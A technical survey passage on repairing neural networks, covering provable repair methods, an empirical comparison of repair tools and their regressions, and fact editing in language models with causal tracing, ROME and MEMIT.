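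The third test used a network of 13,350 weights from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The network's five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. The safety rule covered a five-dimensional region, but the program that finds linear pieces could handle only two dimensions in a network of this size. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired the network on ten two-dimensional slices of the region, which took 21 seconds. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known violations outside the slices. The proof covers only the slices, which take up no volume in five dimensions, so it could not rule out the 290 violations that remained.

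### Keeping the original architecture

A linear program can also repair an ordinary network if extra constraints keep each neuron's on/off state unchanged at the listed inputs. In the small example, h₃ must stay off at 0.5, which adds the condition 0.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.5. The smallest solution becomes Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.2 and Δ₄ = −0.1. With these changes, the ordinary network gives the required −0.8 and −0.2. The total change is 1.9, compared with 1.73 for PRDNN, but the network needs no second copy.

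*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes APRNN, which likewise changes only the weights of the original network. It can change several layers and runs in polynomial time, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. It also handles activation functions with only some linear pieces, while PRDNN's region repair requires every piece to be linear. APRNN was tested on digit classifiers, ImageNet classifiers and ACAS Xu networks, and the paper reports better speed, scaling and generalisation than PRDNN and Fu and Li's REASSURE.

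*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced PatchPro, tested APRNN separately on adversarial pictures. On VGG19 and ResNet18, two much deeper image classifiers, APRNN corrected lists of up to 1,000 pictures, while PRDNN ran out of time or memory on lists longer than 200. But on a small digit classifier, APRNN corrected none of the pictures in 10 of 15 settings, mostly those with long lists. A small network may not have enough weights to satisfy so many conditions at once.

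APRNN specifies a region by its corners, which is practical for a line or a flat slice but not for all small changes to a picture. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so the box of small changes to a 784-pixel digit image has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶.

### Patching one linear piece

REASSURE finds the linear piece that contains a faulty input and adds a correction that fades out just beyond its edges. A simplified version of Fu and Li's example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

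y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

Suppose y must never exceed 2. At (0.9, 0.9), y is 2.6. Both neurons are on at this input, so the formula for this piece is y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). Adding the correction p = −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ lowers the output to 1.7 at (0.9, 0.9) and to 2 at the corner. Any repair must lower the output by at least 1 at that corner, and this one never changes it by more than 1, so no repair has a smaller maximum change.

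Applied everywhere, p would also change outputs that were already correct. REASSURE therefore builds a gate g out of ReLU neurons. The gate equals 1 inside the piece and falls steeply to 0 outside it. The patch adds

ReLU(p + K(g − 1)) − ReLU(−p + K(g − 1))

where K is at least as large as p ever gets, ignoring its sign. When g is 1, this expression equals p. When g is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive number, so the patch adds nothing. Fu and Li prove that if the gate is steep enough, the patch can't make a correct neighbouring piece incorrect. Because the gate slopes instead of switching abruptly, the repaired function has no jumps.

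They also prove that REASSURE can always find a patch for a faulty input. In an experiment on a simplified aircraft network with three inputs and about 3,000 weights, it repaired all 87 faulty pieces in 2.5 seconds. Each patch added an average of 66 weights, so together the patches had about 5,700, nearly twice as many as the network itself. In their largest test, they corrected the output of a modified AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million weights, on up to 50 photographs. They attached the patch near the end of the network, so the guarantee that it acts locally applies to the activations at that point, not to the photographs themselves.

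Correcting a whole linear piece may not help much with similar pictures, because a piece can be tiny. In the PatchPro paper's tests on two fully connected digit classifiers, REASSURE corrected every listed adversarial picture but at most 11% of other adversarial versions of the same digits.

### Changing several layers with a verifier

PRDNN minimizes the change to one layer, but a change spread over two layers can be smaller. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) gives an example with two outputs, 11 and −11, where the second should be higher by at least 0.1. The smallest single-layer repair changes one weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21. But most of the first output comes from an activation of 0.01 that later layers multiply by 1,000. Setting the weight behind that activation to zero changes the weight by only 0.01 and reduces the first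 output to 1. Changing a weight in the last layer from −1 to 1.1 then raises the second output to 1.1, which brings the total change across both layers to 2.11.

The repair tool 3M-DNN cuts the network in two at a chosen layer and proposes new activations for that layer. A *verifier*, a program that can prove statements about a network's outputs, then helps to find the smallest change to each half that makes the first half produce those activations and the second turn them into the right answer. 3M-DNN repeats this with other activations until its time runs out, then returns the repair with the smallest total change. Every repair it returns is correct on the listed inputs, but a smaller one may exist.

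Refaeli and Katz tested it on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 neurons each and about 18,000 weights, correcting one or two images at a time. Over 2,000 single-image repairs, the largest change to any weight averaged 0.0305 when the repair changed two layers and 0.0307 when it changed one. In a single trial with three layers, the largest change was 0.251, because the search had many more possibilities to cover and found only a poor solution. Changing several layers therefore brought very little benefit in practice, and accuracy afterwards was almost the same as with one layer.

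### Using bounds instead of corners

Another way to cover a region is to calculate limits that the network's outputs can't exceed. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

where x₁ lies between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Each neuron's activation is at most 14, so y can't fall below 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. This takes only one pass through the network, however many corners the region has.

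The limit is safe but loose. The first neuron reaches 14 only when x₂ is 1 and the second only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both reach it at once. The true minimum of y is −0.6. The network would therefore satisfy a specification requiring y to stay above −1, but this calculation would not prove it. Loose limits can also lead a repair to change more than necessary.

PatchPro uses a more precise version that tracks how neurons depend on the inputs. For each neighbourhood, it calculates an upper limit on how far each wrong label's score could exceed the right label's, then trains the patch by gradient descent to lower this limit. Once the limit is below zero for every wrong label, no picture in the neighbourhood can be misclassified. If training stalls, PatchPro splits the neighbourhood into smaller boxes, which have tighter limits.

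The PatchPro paper's tests show how much a guarantee over a region can add to one that covers only individual points. On three classifiers of handwritten digits, PRDNN corrected every adversarial image it was given to repair. But when the experimenters attacked the original digits again, they found new mistakes in the neighbourhoods of at least 97% of them. PatchPro's repairs withstood all such attacks. PatchPro also made 35 ACAS Xu networks satisfy a safety rule, taking an average of 21 seconds each, with a patch as large as the original network.

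PatchPro's results on other pictures are less convincing because it chose the patches using the network's answer to the clean picture, while a car under attack would receive only the altered one. On VGG19, it appeared to protect 93.4% of new test pictures, exactly the network's accuracy before any attack. The paper suggests using a separate program to detect altered pictures and recover the right label, but the patch would then help only if that program worked.

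ProF, a fairness repair method by Ma and colleagues, is designed to use bounds to make a network give the same decision to people who differ only in protected attributes such as gender. It can also allow small differences in other attributes. For each person in the repair set, ProF computes bounds on the last hidden layer's activations over all similar people, and trains the earlier layers to tighten those bounds. It then adjusts the last layer by solving a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solution proves that each person in the repair set receives the same decision as all similar people.

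On four standard datasets, ProF reduced unfairness by an average of 96% across the full data, compared with 71% for the best earlier method. The 96% was measured, not proved, because the proof covers only the groups around people in the repair set. The proof also doesn't show that the shared decision is right. A network that refused everyone a loan could still be proved fair, so ProF includes some of the original training data to preserve accuracy.

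### Alternating repair and verification

The methods so far build the conditions for a proof into the repair. *Counterexample-guided repair* instead uses a verifier to check an ordinary repair and find the next mistake to correct. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, describe it as a loop:

1. Find weights that handle all the counterexamples found so far, while keeping the network's general performance as high as possible.
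2. Ask the verifier for an input in the region that still violates the specification.
3. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 1. If there is none, stop.

When the loop stops, the verifier has proved that the network meets the specification. But the loop may not stop, because each repair can create new violations. Boetius and colleagues established the following results for a verifier that always returns the worst violation:

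| Model | Inputs covered | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, such as linear regression | bounded region with flat sides | yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | box | yes |
| Neural network | bounded region | unknown |
| Neural network | unbounded region | no |

The two positive results also require linear conditions on the output, so a worst violation can always be found at a corner of the region. The region has finitely many corners, and a corner can't violate the specification again once it is on the list. In a deeper network, the worst violation can be anywhere in the region and can move after each repair, so this argument fails.

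Many verifiers stop at the first violation they find, which can keep the loop running forever even for a very simple model. Suppose the model computes θ − x and its output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. The answer is θ = 1. Each repair raises θ just enough to handle the latest violation. If θ starts at 0, a verifier that returns the worst violation gives x = 1, and the next repair sets θ to 1 and ends the loop. A verifier that returns any violation might give x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2, in which case θ never reaches 1/2.

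Such an unlucky sequence seems to be rare. Boetius and colleagues repaired digit classifiers, ACAS Xu networks and two kinds of smaller network with both types of verifier. On the digit classifiers and ACAS Xu networks, the verifier that stopped early usually led to a faster repair, because finding the worst violation took so long. For the digit classifiers, it was faster still to start with a simple attack program, which can find violations but can't prove that none remain, and use the verifier only once the attacks failed.

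### Limits of a proof

All these methods require a specification that a computer can check. Under Fu and Li's aircraft rule, the network must advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They can write "near" and "from the left" as ranges for three numbers. Nobody can write a similar rule in terms of pixels for "every picture of a person wheeling a bicycle". An engineer could specify small changes to known photographs, but that specification would not cover a photograph of a new pedestrian on a different street.

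Even a numerical rule may not fit the method. The ACAS Xu rule that Sotoudeh and Thakur used allows either of two pieces of advice, but a linear program can't express an either-or condition, so at each point they required whichever of the two the faulty network already scored higher. This stricter rule could exclude some acceptable repairs.

Computation also limits what a proof can cover. For image networks larger than digit classifiers, PatchPro applies its patches to activations near the end of the network and estimates the range of those activations from sample attacks. This makes the repair practical, but the repair no longer comes with a proof. The networks in these experiments are also far smaller than language models with billions of weights.

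A provably correct repair can do as much damage outside the specified region as any other repair. In the PatchPro paper's tests on the 35 aircraft networks, PRDNN corrected all the listed violations but changed the advice in an average of 89% of 5,000 test situations, and REASSURE did so in 85%.

A proof that a repair is correct also does not identify the cause of the fault. PRDNN found a provably correct repair for the same 752 photographs in each of seven SqueezeNet layers, so a successful repair to one layer does not show that the fault was in that layer.

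## How well repair methods work and what they damage

The results so far come from different networks, different pictures and different definitions of success, so they can't show which repair method works best. You and colleagues compared 16 of their 36 methods under one set of rules. They left out one method because of its age and 19 because they could not reproduce or adapt them. They ran the rest on five image classifiers:

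| Pictures | Network | Layers | Accuracy before repair | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet5 | 8 | 97.90% | 5,000 |
| UTKFace (faces, two classes) | FaceNet | 11 | 90.33% | 1,976 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 42 | 86.22% | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10S (CIFAR-10, partly without colour) | ResNet18 | 69 | 65.54% | 10,000 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | DenseNet121 | 249 | 71.70% | 25,000 |

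### Keeping test pictures out of the repair

Every classifier, including the one for CIFAR-10, had separate images for training, repair, validation and testing. You et al. first checked that they could reproduce each method's published results, then ran each method three times on each classifier and averaged the scores.

Papers that use test pictures to repair a network overstate their results, because the network can memorise the failures it trains on. Arachne, for example, did worse on pictures it had not used for the repair.

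Choosing between candidate repairs on the test set also inflates the score. Suppose 20 candidates would each correct 10% of failures on average. On a sample of 100 failures, the best of the 20 will typically correct about 16 by chance. A researcher who selects that repair and reports its score on the same sample will claim about 16% instead of 10%.

### What the scores measure

The *accuracy change* is relative to the original accuracy. A network that falls from 86.22% to 81.54% has lost 4.68 percentage points, which the study lists as −5.43%.

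The *repair rate* is the share of the original errors that the repaired network gets right. The formula printed in the study divides by all test inputs instead, but that can't be what the researchers measured. The digit classifier got 105 of its 5,000 test pictures wrong, so the printed formula could never give more than 2.1%, yet Apricot's listed repair rate is 73.97%. Dividing by the 105 errors fits that figure, because 73.97% of 105 is 77.67, the average of three whole numbers that add up to 233. It also fits the 1.16-point rise in accuracy, since Apricot corrected the network's answers on about 78 pictures and broke about 20, a net gain of 58 in 5,000.

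The *regression rate* is the number of regressions divided by the total number of test inputs, so it is on a different scale from the repair rate. For the digit classifier, 1% is one picture in the repair rate but 50 pictures in the regression rate.

*Attack success* measures how often a small, deliberate change to a picture makes the repaired network misclassify it. Lower is better. The printed formula again divides by all test inputs and counts only pictures the network classified correctly before the attack, so attack success could never exceed accuracy. Several listed values do exceed it, including 85.20% for a network with 64.13% accuracy. The researchers probably either divided by only the correctly classified pictures or also counted pictures the network had misclassified before the attack.

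The *fairness gap* compares the probabilities the network assigns to a favourable label for two groups. Suppose that, among people who should receive the label, the average probability is 0.90 for one group and 0.84 for the other. Among people who should not receive it, the averages are 0.10 and 0.08. The differences are 0.06 and 0.02, and the fairness gap is their average, 0.04. In UTKFace the groups differ by race, while in CIFAR-10S they are colour and greyscale pictures, which test the same kind of imbalance without involving people.

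### How many errors the methods corrected

Whole-model methods corrected an average of 14.82% of the errors, neuron-level methods 7.32% and layer-level methods 5.99%. Plain averages of the individual results are 19.5%, 7.2% and 4.9%, which leaves the order unchanged. The layer-level average comes from only six results from two methods, 3M-DNN and REASSURE. To save computation, You and colleagues let 3M-DNN change only one part of each network.

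The averages also leave out the worst outcomes. Of the 80 combinations of method and classifier, 17 produced no score, mostly because the method didn't suit the network or the data. In five of the 17, the repair reduced accuracy by more than 10%, and all five were whole-model repairs. Three of them used editable training, which prepares a network for later corrections.

You et al. report that only 11 of the remaining 63 results combined a repair rate above 5% with no loss of accuracy, but their results table contains 12. Seven of those 12 were on the digit classifier, and whole-model methods produced 11 of the 12.

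The accuracy figures do not support a simple ranking by level. Neuron-level methods lowered accuracy by 1.01% on average, but two of the eight, I-REPAIR and INNER, account for about three quarters of the total loss. Both use training to change the neurons they select. INNER, for example, adjusts them so that failing pictures produce internal features more like those of passing pictures. Arachne, which searches for new values instead, lowered accuracy by only 0.08% on average. This is evidence against the "synergy" argument, which suggests that changing individual neurons is harmful in itself, and the size of the changes seems to matter more.

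### Fixes and regressions

Converting the rates into numbers of pictures makes them easier to compare:

| Method | Test set | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | MNIST | 78 | 20 | +1.16 |
| HUDD | CIFAR-10S | 987 | 659 | +3.28 |
| FSGMix | ImageNet | 917 | 878 | +0.16 |
| Editable training | CIFAR-10S | 1,257 | 1,245 | −0.06 |
| Arachne | CIFAR-10 | 37 | 38 | −0.01 |
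| I-REPAIR | CIFAR-10 | 135 | 368 | −4.68 |
| INNER | CIFAR-10S | 457 | 960 | −5.01 |

Editable training had one of the highest repair rates on CIFAR-10S, at 36.49%, but it introduced almost exactly as many errors as it fixed. (The printed rates imply 12 more fixes than new errors, which should have raised accuracy slightly.) A second network trained from new random weights to the same accuracy would also "repair" many of the first network's errors and introduce as many others. A high repair rate may mean only that the new network is different, so this measure favors methods that retrain heavily.

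Average regression rates were 0.94% for layer-level methods, 1.72% for neuron-level methods and 1.94% for whole-model methods. The table lists a regression rate of 34.27% for HybridRepair on CIFAR-10S, which must be wrong because accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The repair rate and accuracy imply a regression rate of about 2.8%.

The methods that caused the fewest regressions usually corrected few errors. For example, GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to weights and keeps the useful ones, caused no regressions on four of the classifiers but also corrected none of their errors.

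### Attacks and fairness

Some repairs had large effects that accuracy does not measure. On the digit classifier, Apricot cut attack success by about 70% and editable training cut it by about 80%, although the results for editable training varied widely between runs. HUDD gave the largest accuracy gain in the study but made attacks more successful on all five classifiers. You et al. suggest that HUDD overfits to a few failing pictures.

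Repair mostly had small effects on fairness. The worst was on UTKFace, where 3M-DNN increased the fairness gap by 44%, but only from about 0.020 to 0.029. INNER reduced the original gap by a third, to 0.013. On CIFAR-10S, where the original gap was much larger at about 0.32, INNER reduced it by 8% but also lowered accuracy by five points.

### Larger networks

The average repair rate among methods that produced a score was 25% on MNIST, 10% on UTKFace, 9% on CIFAR-10, 8% on CIFAR-10S and 4% on ImageNet. Apricot's repair rate fell from 74% on MNIST to under 3% on CIFAR-10S, and the method ruined the ImageNet network. You et al. conclude that current methods suit small networks better than large ones.

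Network size may not be the main reason. The five classifiers also differ in their images, number of classes and original accuracy. They are ordered by number of layers, but DenseNet121 in its standard form has fewer weights than ResNet18 (about 8 million versus 11 million). FSGMix also corrected 13% of the errors on ImageNet, but about 2% or less on the three medium-sized classifiers.

An earlier comparison, *AIREPAIR* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2022), separates some of these factors by repairing ResNet classifiers with 18, 34 and 50 layers on two datasets. On CIFAR-10, where the networks started above 91% accuracy, Apricot made all three less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they started below 48%. Apricot raised their accuracy by 9 to 14 points and DeepRepair by 11 to 21, with larger gains at 50 layers than at 18. Weak networks seem easier to repair than strong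 ones, whatever their size. But ResNets can score much higher than 48% on CIFAR-100, so these were probably undertrained, and more ordinary training might have helped as much.

### Running times

Layer-level methods were the fastest, and 3M-DNN took less than a minute on each of the four classifiers it could handle. Editable training was the slowest, taking 323 hours on CIFAR-10S. HUDD and Arachne each took about a minute on MNIST, but on ImageNet HUDD took 12 hours and Arachne took nearly eight.

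Changing only a few neurons didn't guarantee a quick repair. I-REPAIR ran for 144 hours on an ImageNet network. CARE, which estimates each neuron's causal influence before searching for new weights, ran for 65 hours on the same network without correcting any errors.

### DistrRep's results

DistrRep, which makes a separate patch for each dangerous kind of mistake, ran on three of the five classifiers:

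| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10S | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after repair | 85.63% | 64.13% | 70.43% |
| Relative accuracy change | −0.68% | −2.16% | −1.78% |
| Repair rate | 1.40% | 4.51% | 0.20% |
| Regression rate | 0.75% | 2.97% | 1.32% |
| Attack success | 59.73% | 85.20% | 83.27% |
| Relative change in attack success | 4.73% better | 4.80% worse | 1.05% worse |
| Fairness gap | not measured | 0.3108 (2.50% better) | not measured |
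| Running time | 1 h 39 min | 1 h 24 min | 3 h 20 min |

On all three datasets, the repair method caused more misclassifications than it corrected. On CIFAR-10 it corrected about 10 and caused about 38, and on ImageNet it corrected about 14 and caused about 330.

The study arguably scored DistrRep on a task it was not designed for. DistrRep accepts some loss of accuracy to reduce dangerous mistakes, as in its original driving experiment. None of the three datasets here comes with risk levels, so You and colleagues extended the priority for vehicles that they had assumed for CIFAR-10 to the other two. Six of CIFAR-10's ten classes are animals, so a repair that concentrates on vehicles would leave many errors uncorrected.

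This explains the low repair rates better than it explains the regressions. It also doesn't show that DistrRep succeeded at its own task, because none of the scores measures whether mistakes about vehicles became rarer. The study is good evidence against using DistrRep for general repair, but it provides little evidence about the method's value for reducing risk. The one fairness result slightly favours DistrRep, although You and colleagues advise against using it where fairness matters.

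### Averaging the old and new networks

An engineer can reduce regressions by keeping the original network and combining its outputs with the repaired network's. The simplest way is to average the probabilities that the two networks assign to each label.

Suppose the car's original classifier gives a real rider a 90% probability of being a rider, and the repaired one gives 40%. The average is 65%, so averaging removes the regression. For a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle, the original gives "rider" a probability of 55% and the repaired network gives it 20%. The average is 37.5%, so averaging keeps the correction. But if the original had given "rider" 95% for the pedestrian, the average would be 57.5% and averaging would undo the correction. Averaging tends to preserve the mistakes that the original network made with the highest confidence.

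You et al. tried this and four other ways of combining the networks. One takes a majority vote and breaks ties in favor of the more confident network. Because there are only two networks, every disagreement is a tie, and the more confident network always prevails. The other three first adjust for how reliable each network's confidence is. One of these needs correct labels, and the other two estimate uncertainty by adding noise to the picture or switching off random neurons.

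They tested five combinations of repair method and classifier and showed detailed results for one, Apricot on UTKFace. Regressions, attack success and the fairness gap were all lower than with the repaired network alone, and accuracy stayed relatively high. They report similar trends for the other four combinations. The technique has to run two networks on every picture, and they acknowledge that it treats the side effects without removing their cause.

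Other research suggests that regressions are easier to reduce than to eliminate. *RegTrieve* (Cao, Xiang et al., 2025) combined models in a spoken question-answering system and reduced the whole system's regressions with almost no effect on its accuracy. *Mitigating regression faults induced by feature evolution in deep learning systems* (Yu, Wang et al., 2025) introduced FeaProtect, which acts during training and reduced regressions by 50.6% to 56.4% more than earlier methods of that kind. Combining it with techniques applied after training helped further.

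### Predicting whether a repair will work

A repair can take days and achieve nothing, so it would be useful to predict the outcome first. Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues tried this with Arachne in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*. They used it to repair the three most common kinds of mistake in each of three classifiers, and recorded which pictures each classifier newly got right or wrong. They then trained simple statistical models to predict these changes from four measures of the original network's output: the spread of the probabilities, the gap between the top two, the probability of the right label, and the loss.

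Arachne was least successful at fixing mistakes that the network made with high confidence. The correct answers it broke tended to be ones the network had given with low confidence. The car's classifier calls the pedestrian wheeling a bicycle a rider with only 55% probability, so that mistake should be fairly easy to fix. It classifies the half-hidden rider correctly with only 51% probability, so a repair would have a high risk of breaking that answer.

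Regressions were easier to predict than repairs. Given one picture that the network began to misclassify after Arachne's repair and one that it still classified correctly, the prediction models ranked the first as more at risk 93% of the time. Given one picture that the repair fixed and one that it didn't, they ranked the fixed one as more likely to be repaired 77% of the time.

These tests used equal numbers of broken and unbroken pictures, but real regressions are rare. At the error rates that Ishimoto and colleagues report, the models catch 91% of broken pictures but also flag about 16% of the others. If a repair breaks 3% of correct answers, about 85% of the warnings would be false alarms. The training and test pictures also came from the same nine repairs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would work on a new network.

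A follow-up by Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues (2025), *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks*, covered four repair methods and ten datasets. The method chosen using the predictions met the developer's needs in 16 of 24 cases, and choosing this way took on average only 16% less time than a naive approach.

### Why companies rarely use these methods

*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers about testing networks that change over time. The later comparison of repair methods cites these interviews to give two reasons why industry has not adopted the methods. Developers don't trust results that come from different datasets and non-standard tests, and they worry that a repair will improve accuracy while damaging robustness, fairness or behaviour that users rely on. The comparison gives both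 concerns some support.

Many practitioners may not have considered the evidence on repair methods. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) gave 18 practitioners an imaginary computer-vision model and asked them to decide whether to deploy it or deal with its failures. All had worked in companies or public organisations for at least three years. Most didn't know the research on debugging such models, and they generally didn't use its tools, even where these might have helped.

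Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, found doubts about fully automatic tools among the four academic researchers they interviewed. One said that a single tool for testing, debugging and repair would be hard to maintain as data and uses changed. Another had found that a model did badly on names associated with one ethnic group, and fixed the problem by finding more data with such names and retraining. Because the sample was small and entirely academic, this is weak evidence about industry.

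Companies usually repair networks by retraining them. Nakagawa and colleagues, most of whom work at Fujitsu, write that newer methods face a further obstacle because many customers are not computing experts and expect a repaired network to behave like repaired software, with nothing else broken. Some customers and products require only that overall accuracy doesn't fall. Others require that the repair cause no new errors on pictures in the repaired category. In Fujitsu's own trial, the repair met the weaker requirement for both categories of car picture but failed the stricter one for partly hidden cars.

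## Locating and editing facts in language models

*Model editing* aims to change one fact in a language model without changing anything else. The fact may be out of date, such as who runs a company, or the model may have learned it wrongly. Fine-tuning can correct it, but the best-known editing methods first try to find where the model stores the fact, then change only that part. They therefore directly test *causal localisation*, the practice of finding which parts of a network carry a behaviour by intervening on its activations. If localisation works, it should help engineers change the behaviour.

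### Tracing a fact through the network

A language model reads text as *tokens* (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The Space Needle is in downtown", a good model gives "Seattle" a high probability. For each token the model keeps a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, and every layer adds the outputs of two components to it. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, and the *MLP*, a small two-layer network, processes each token separately. Information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones. The model computes its prediction from the last token's hidden state after the last layer.

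Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced *causal tracing* to find where in this process "Space Needle" leads to "Seattle". It runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researcher saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
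3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again but puts one saved hidden state back in its place. The remaining layers then run as usual.

If restoring a hidden state h brings back the right answer, h must carry information that the answer depends on. The measure is

indirect effect of h = P(right answer, h restored) − P(right answer, corrupted)

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) measured the probability of "Seattle" on one prompt about the Space Needle as 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.6 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.599, or 65% of the probability the noise had removed. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together.

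Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model predicts the answer there. At the last token of the name, restoring the MLP's output brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's output brought back only 1.6.

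Meng and colleagues also held the MLPs at that token in their corrupted condition while restoring earlier states. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so its effect must have passed through the MLPs above it. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt.

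### Writing in a new fact with ROME

The editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats part of an MLP as a store of keys and values. The MLP's second matrix, W, maps a list of activations k, the *key*, to a *value* v = Wk. The key identifies the subject, and the value holds what the model recalls about it. To edit the Space Needle's location to Paris, ROME needs a key k\*, a new value v\*, and a change to W that makes it map k\* to v\*.

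ROME finds the key by running the model on the name after 50 short random openings and averaging the activations. It uses gradient descent, without changing any weights, to find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs v\* at the end of the name. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

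The last step is to find a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\* exactly and disturbs the existing pairs as little as possible. With the old keys as the columns of K and C = KKᵀ, the solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text. The change is a column multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a *rank-one* matrix.

In a two-by-two example of the calculation, with semicolons separating matrix rows, W = [1 0; 0 1] returns every key unchanged. The old keys are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so C = [4 0; 0 1]. The new key k\* = (1, 1) should return v\* = (1, 3).

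1. At present Wk\* = (1, 1), which misses the target by (0, 2).
2. C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1).
3. (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so Λ = (0, 2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6).
4. The change is Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ = [0 0; 0.4 1.6], so Ŵ = [1 0; 0.4 2.6].

The new matrix returns (1, 3) for k\*, as required. But the old key (2, 0) now returns (2, 0.8) instead of (2, 0), and (0, 1) returns (0, 2.6) instead of (0, 1). The squared errors on the old keys total 3.2. Leaving out C would give the change [0 0; 1 1] and a total of 5, because that change acts more strongly along the direction in which the old keys are largest. Any change to the matrix would cause some error here, because the old keys cover both available directions.

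### Measuring an edit

To test edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". False statements make a harder test because the model doesn't already half believe them. Three scores became standard:

- *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
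- *Generalisation* is the same share for reworded prompts.
- *Specificity* is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer, still correct there, remains more probable than the new one.

These are the results for 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
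| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to similar subjects or failed to carry it over to reworded prompts, while ROME mostly avoided both problems. After ROME's edit about Pierre Curie, the model credited Curie with the first vaccine but did not change its description of the physicist Robert Millikan's field. After edits with two other methods, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist. Fifteen volunteers found the text generated after ROME edits more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text generated after the limited form of fine-tuning.

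Efficacy is an easy test to pass because an edit only has to make the new answer more probable than the old one. An edit that gives the new answer a probability of 3% and the old one 2% succeeds, even if the model would say something else. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's most famous landmark. Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, one at a time.

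Their follow-up method, MEMIT, edits many facts together and spreads the changes over several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that it handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. For each layer, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) writes it out, the change is

Δ = (M − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the new keys and M their target values. MEMIT doesn't insist on an exact match. In the two-by-two example it would return about (1, 2.1) instead of (1, 3), and the error on the old keys would fall from 3.2 to about 1.

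### Whether tracing shows where to edit

ROME edits a middle layer because causal tracing effects are largest there on average. Hase and colleagues noticed that individual facts often differ from this average. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, ROME normally edits layer 6, but causal tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, editing at layer 6 should work less well for those facts.

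They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They then edited each fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Their main measure of success, the *rewrite score*, is stricter than efficacy:

rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − its probability before) / (1 − its probability before)

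An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly worse for facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score across all facts and layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

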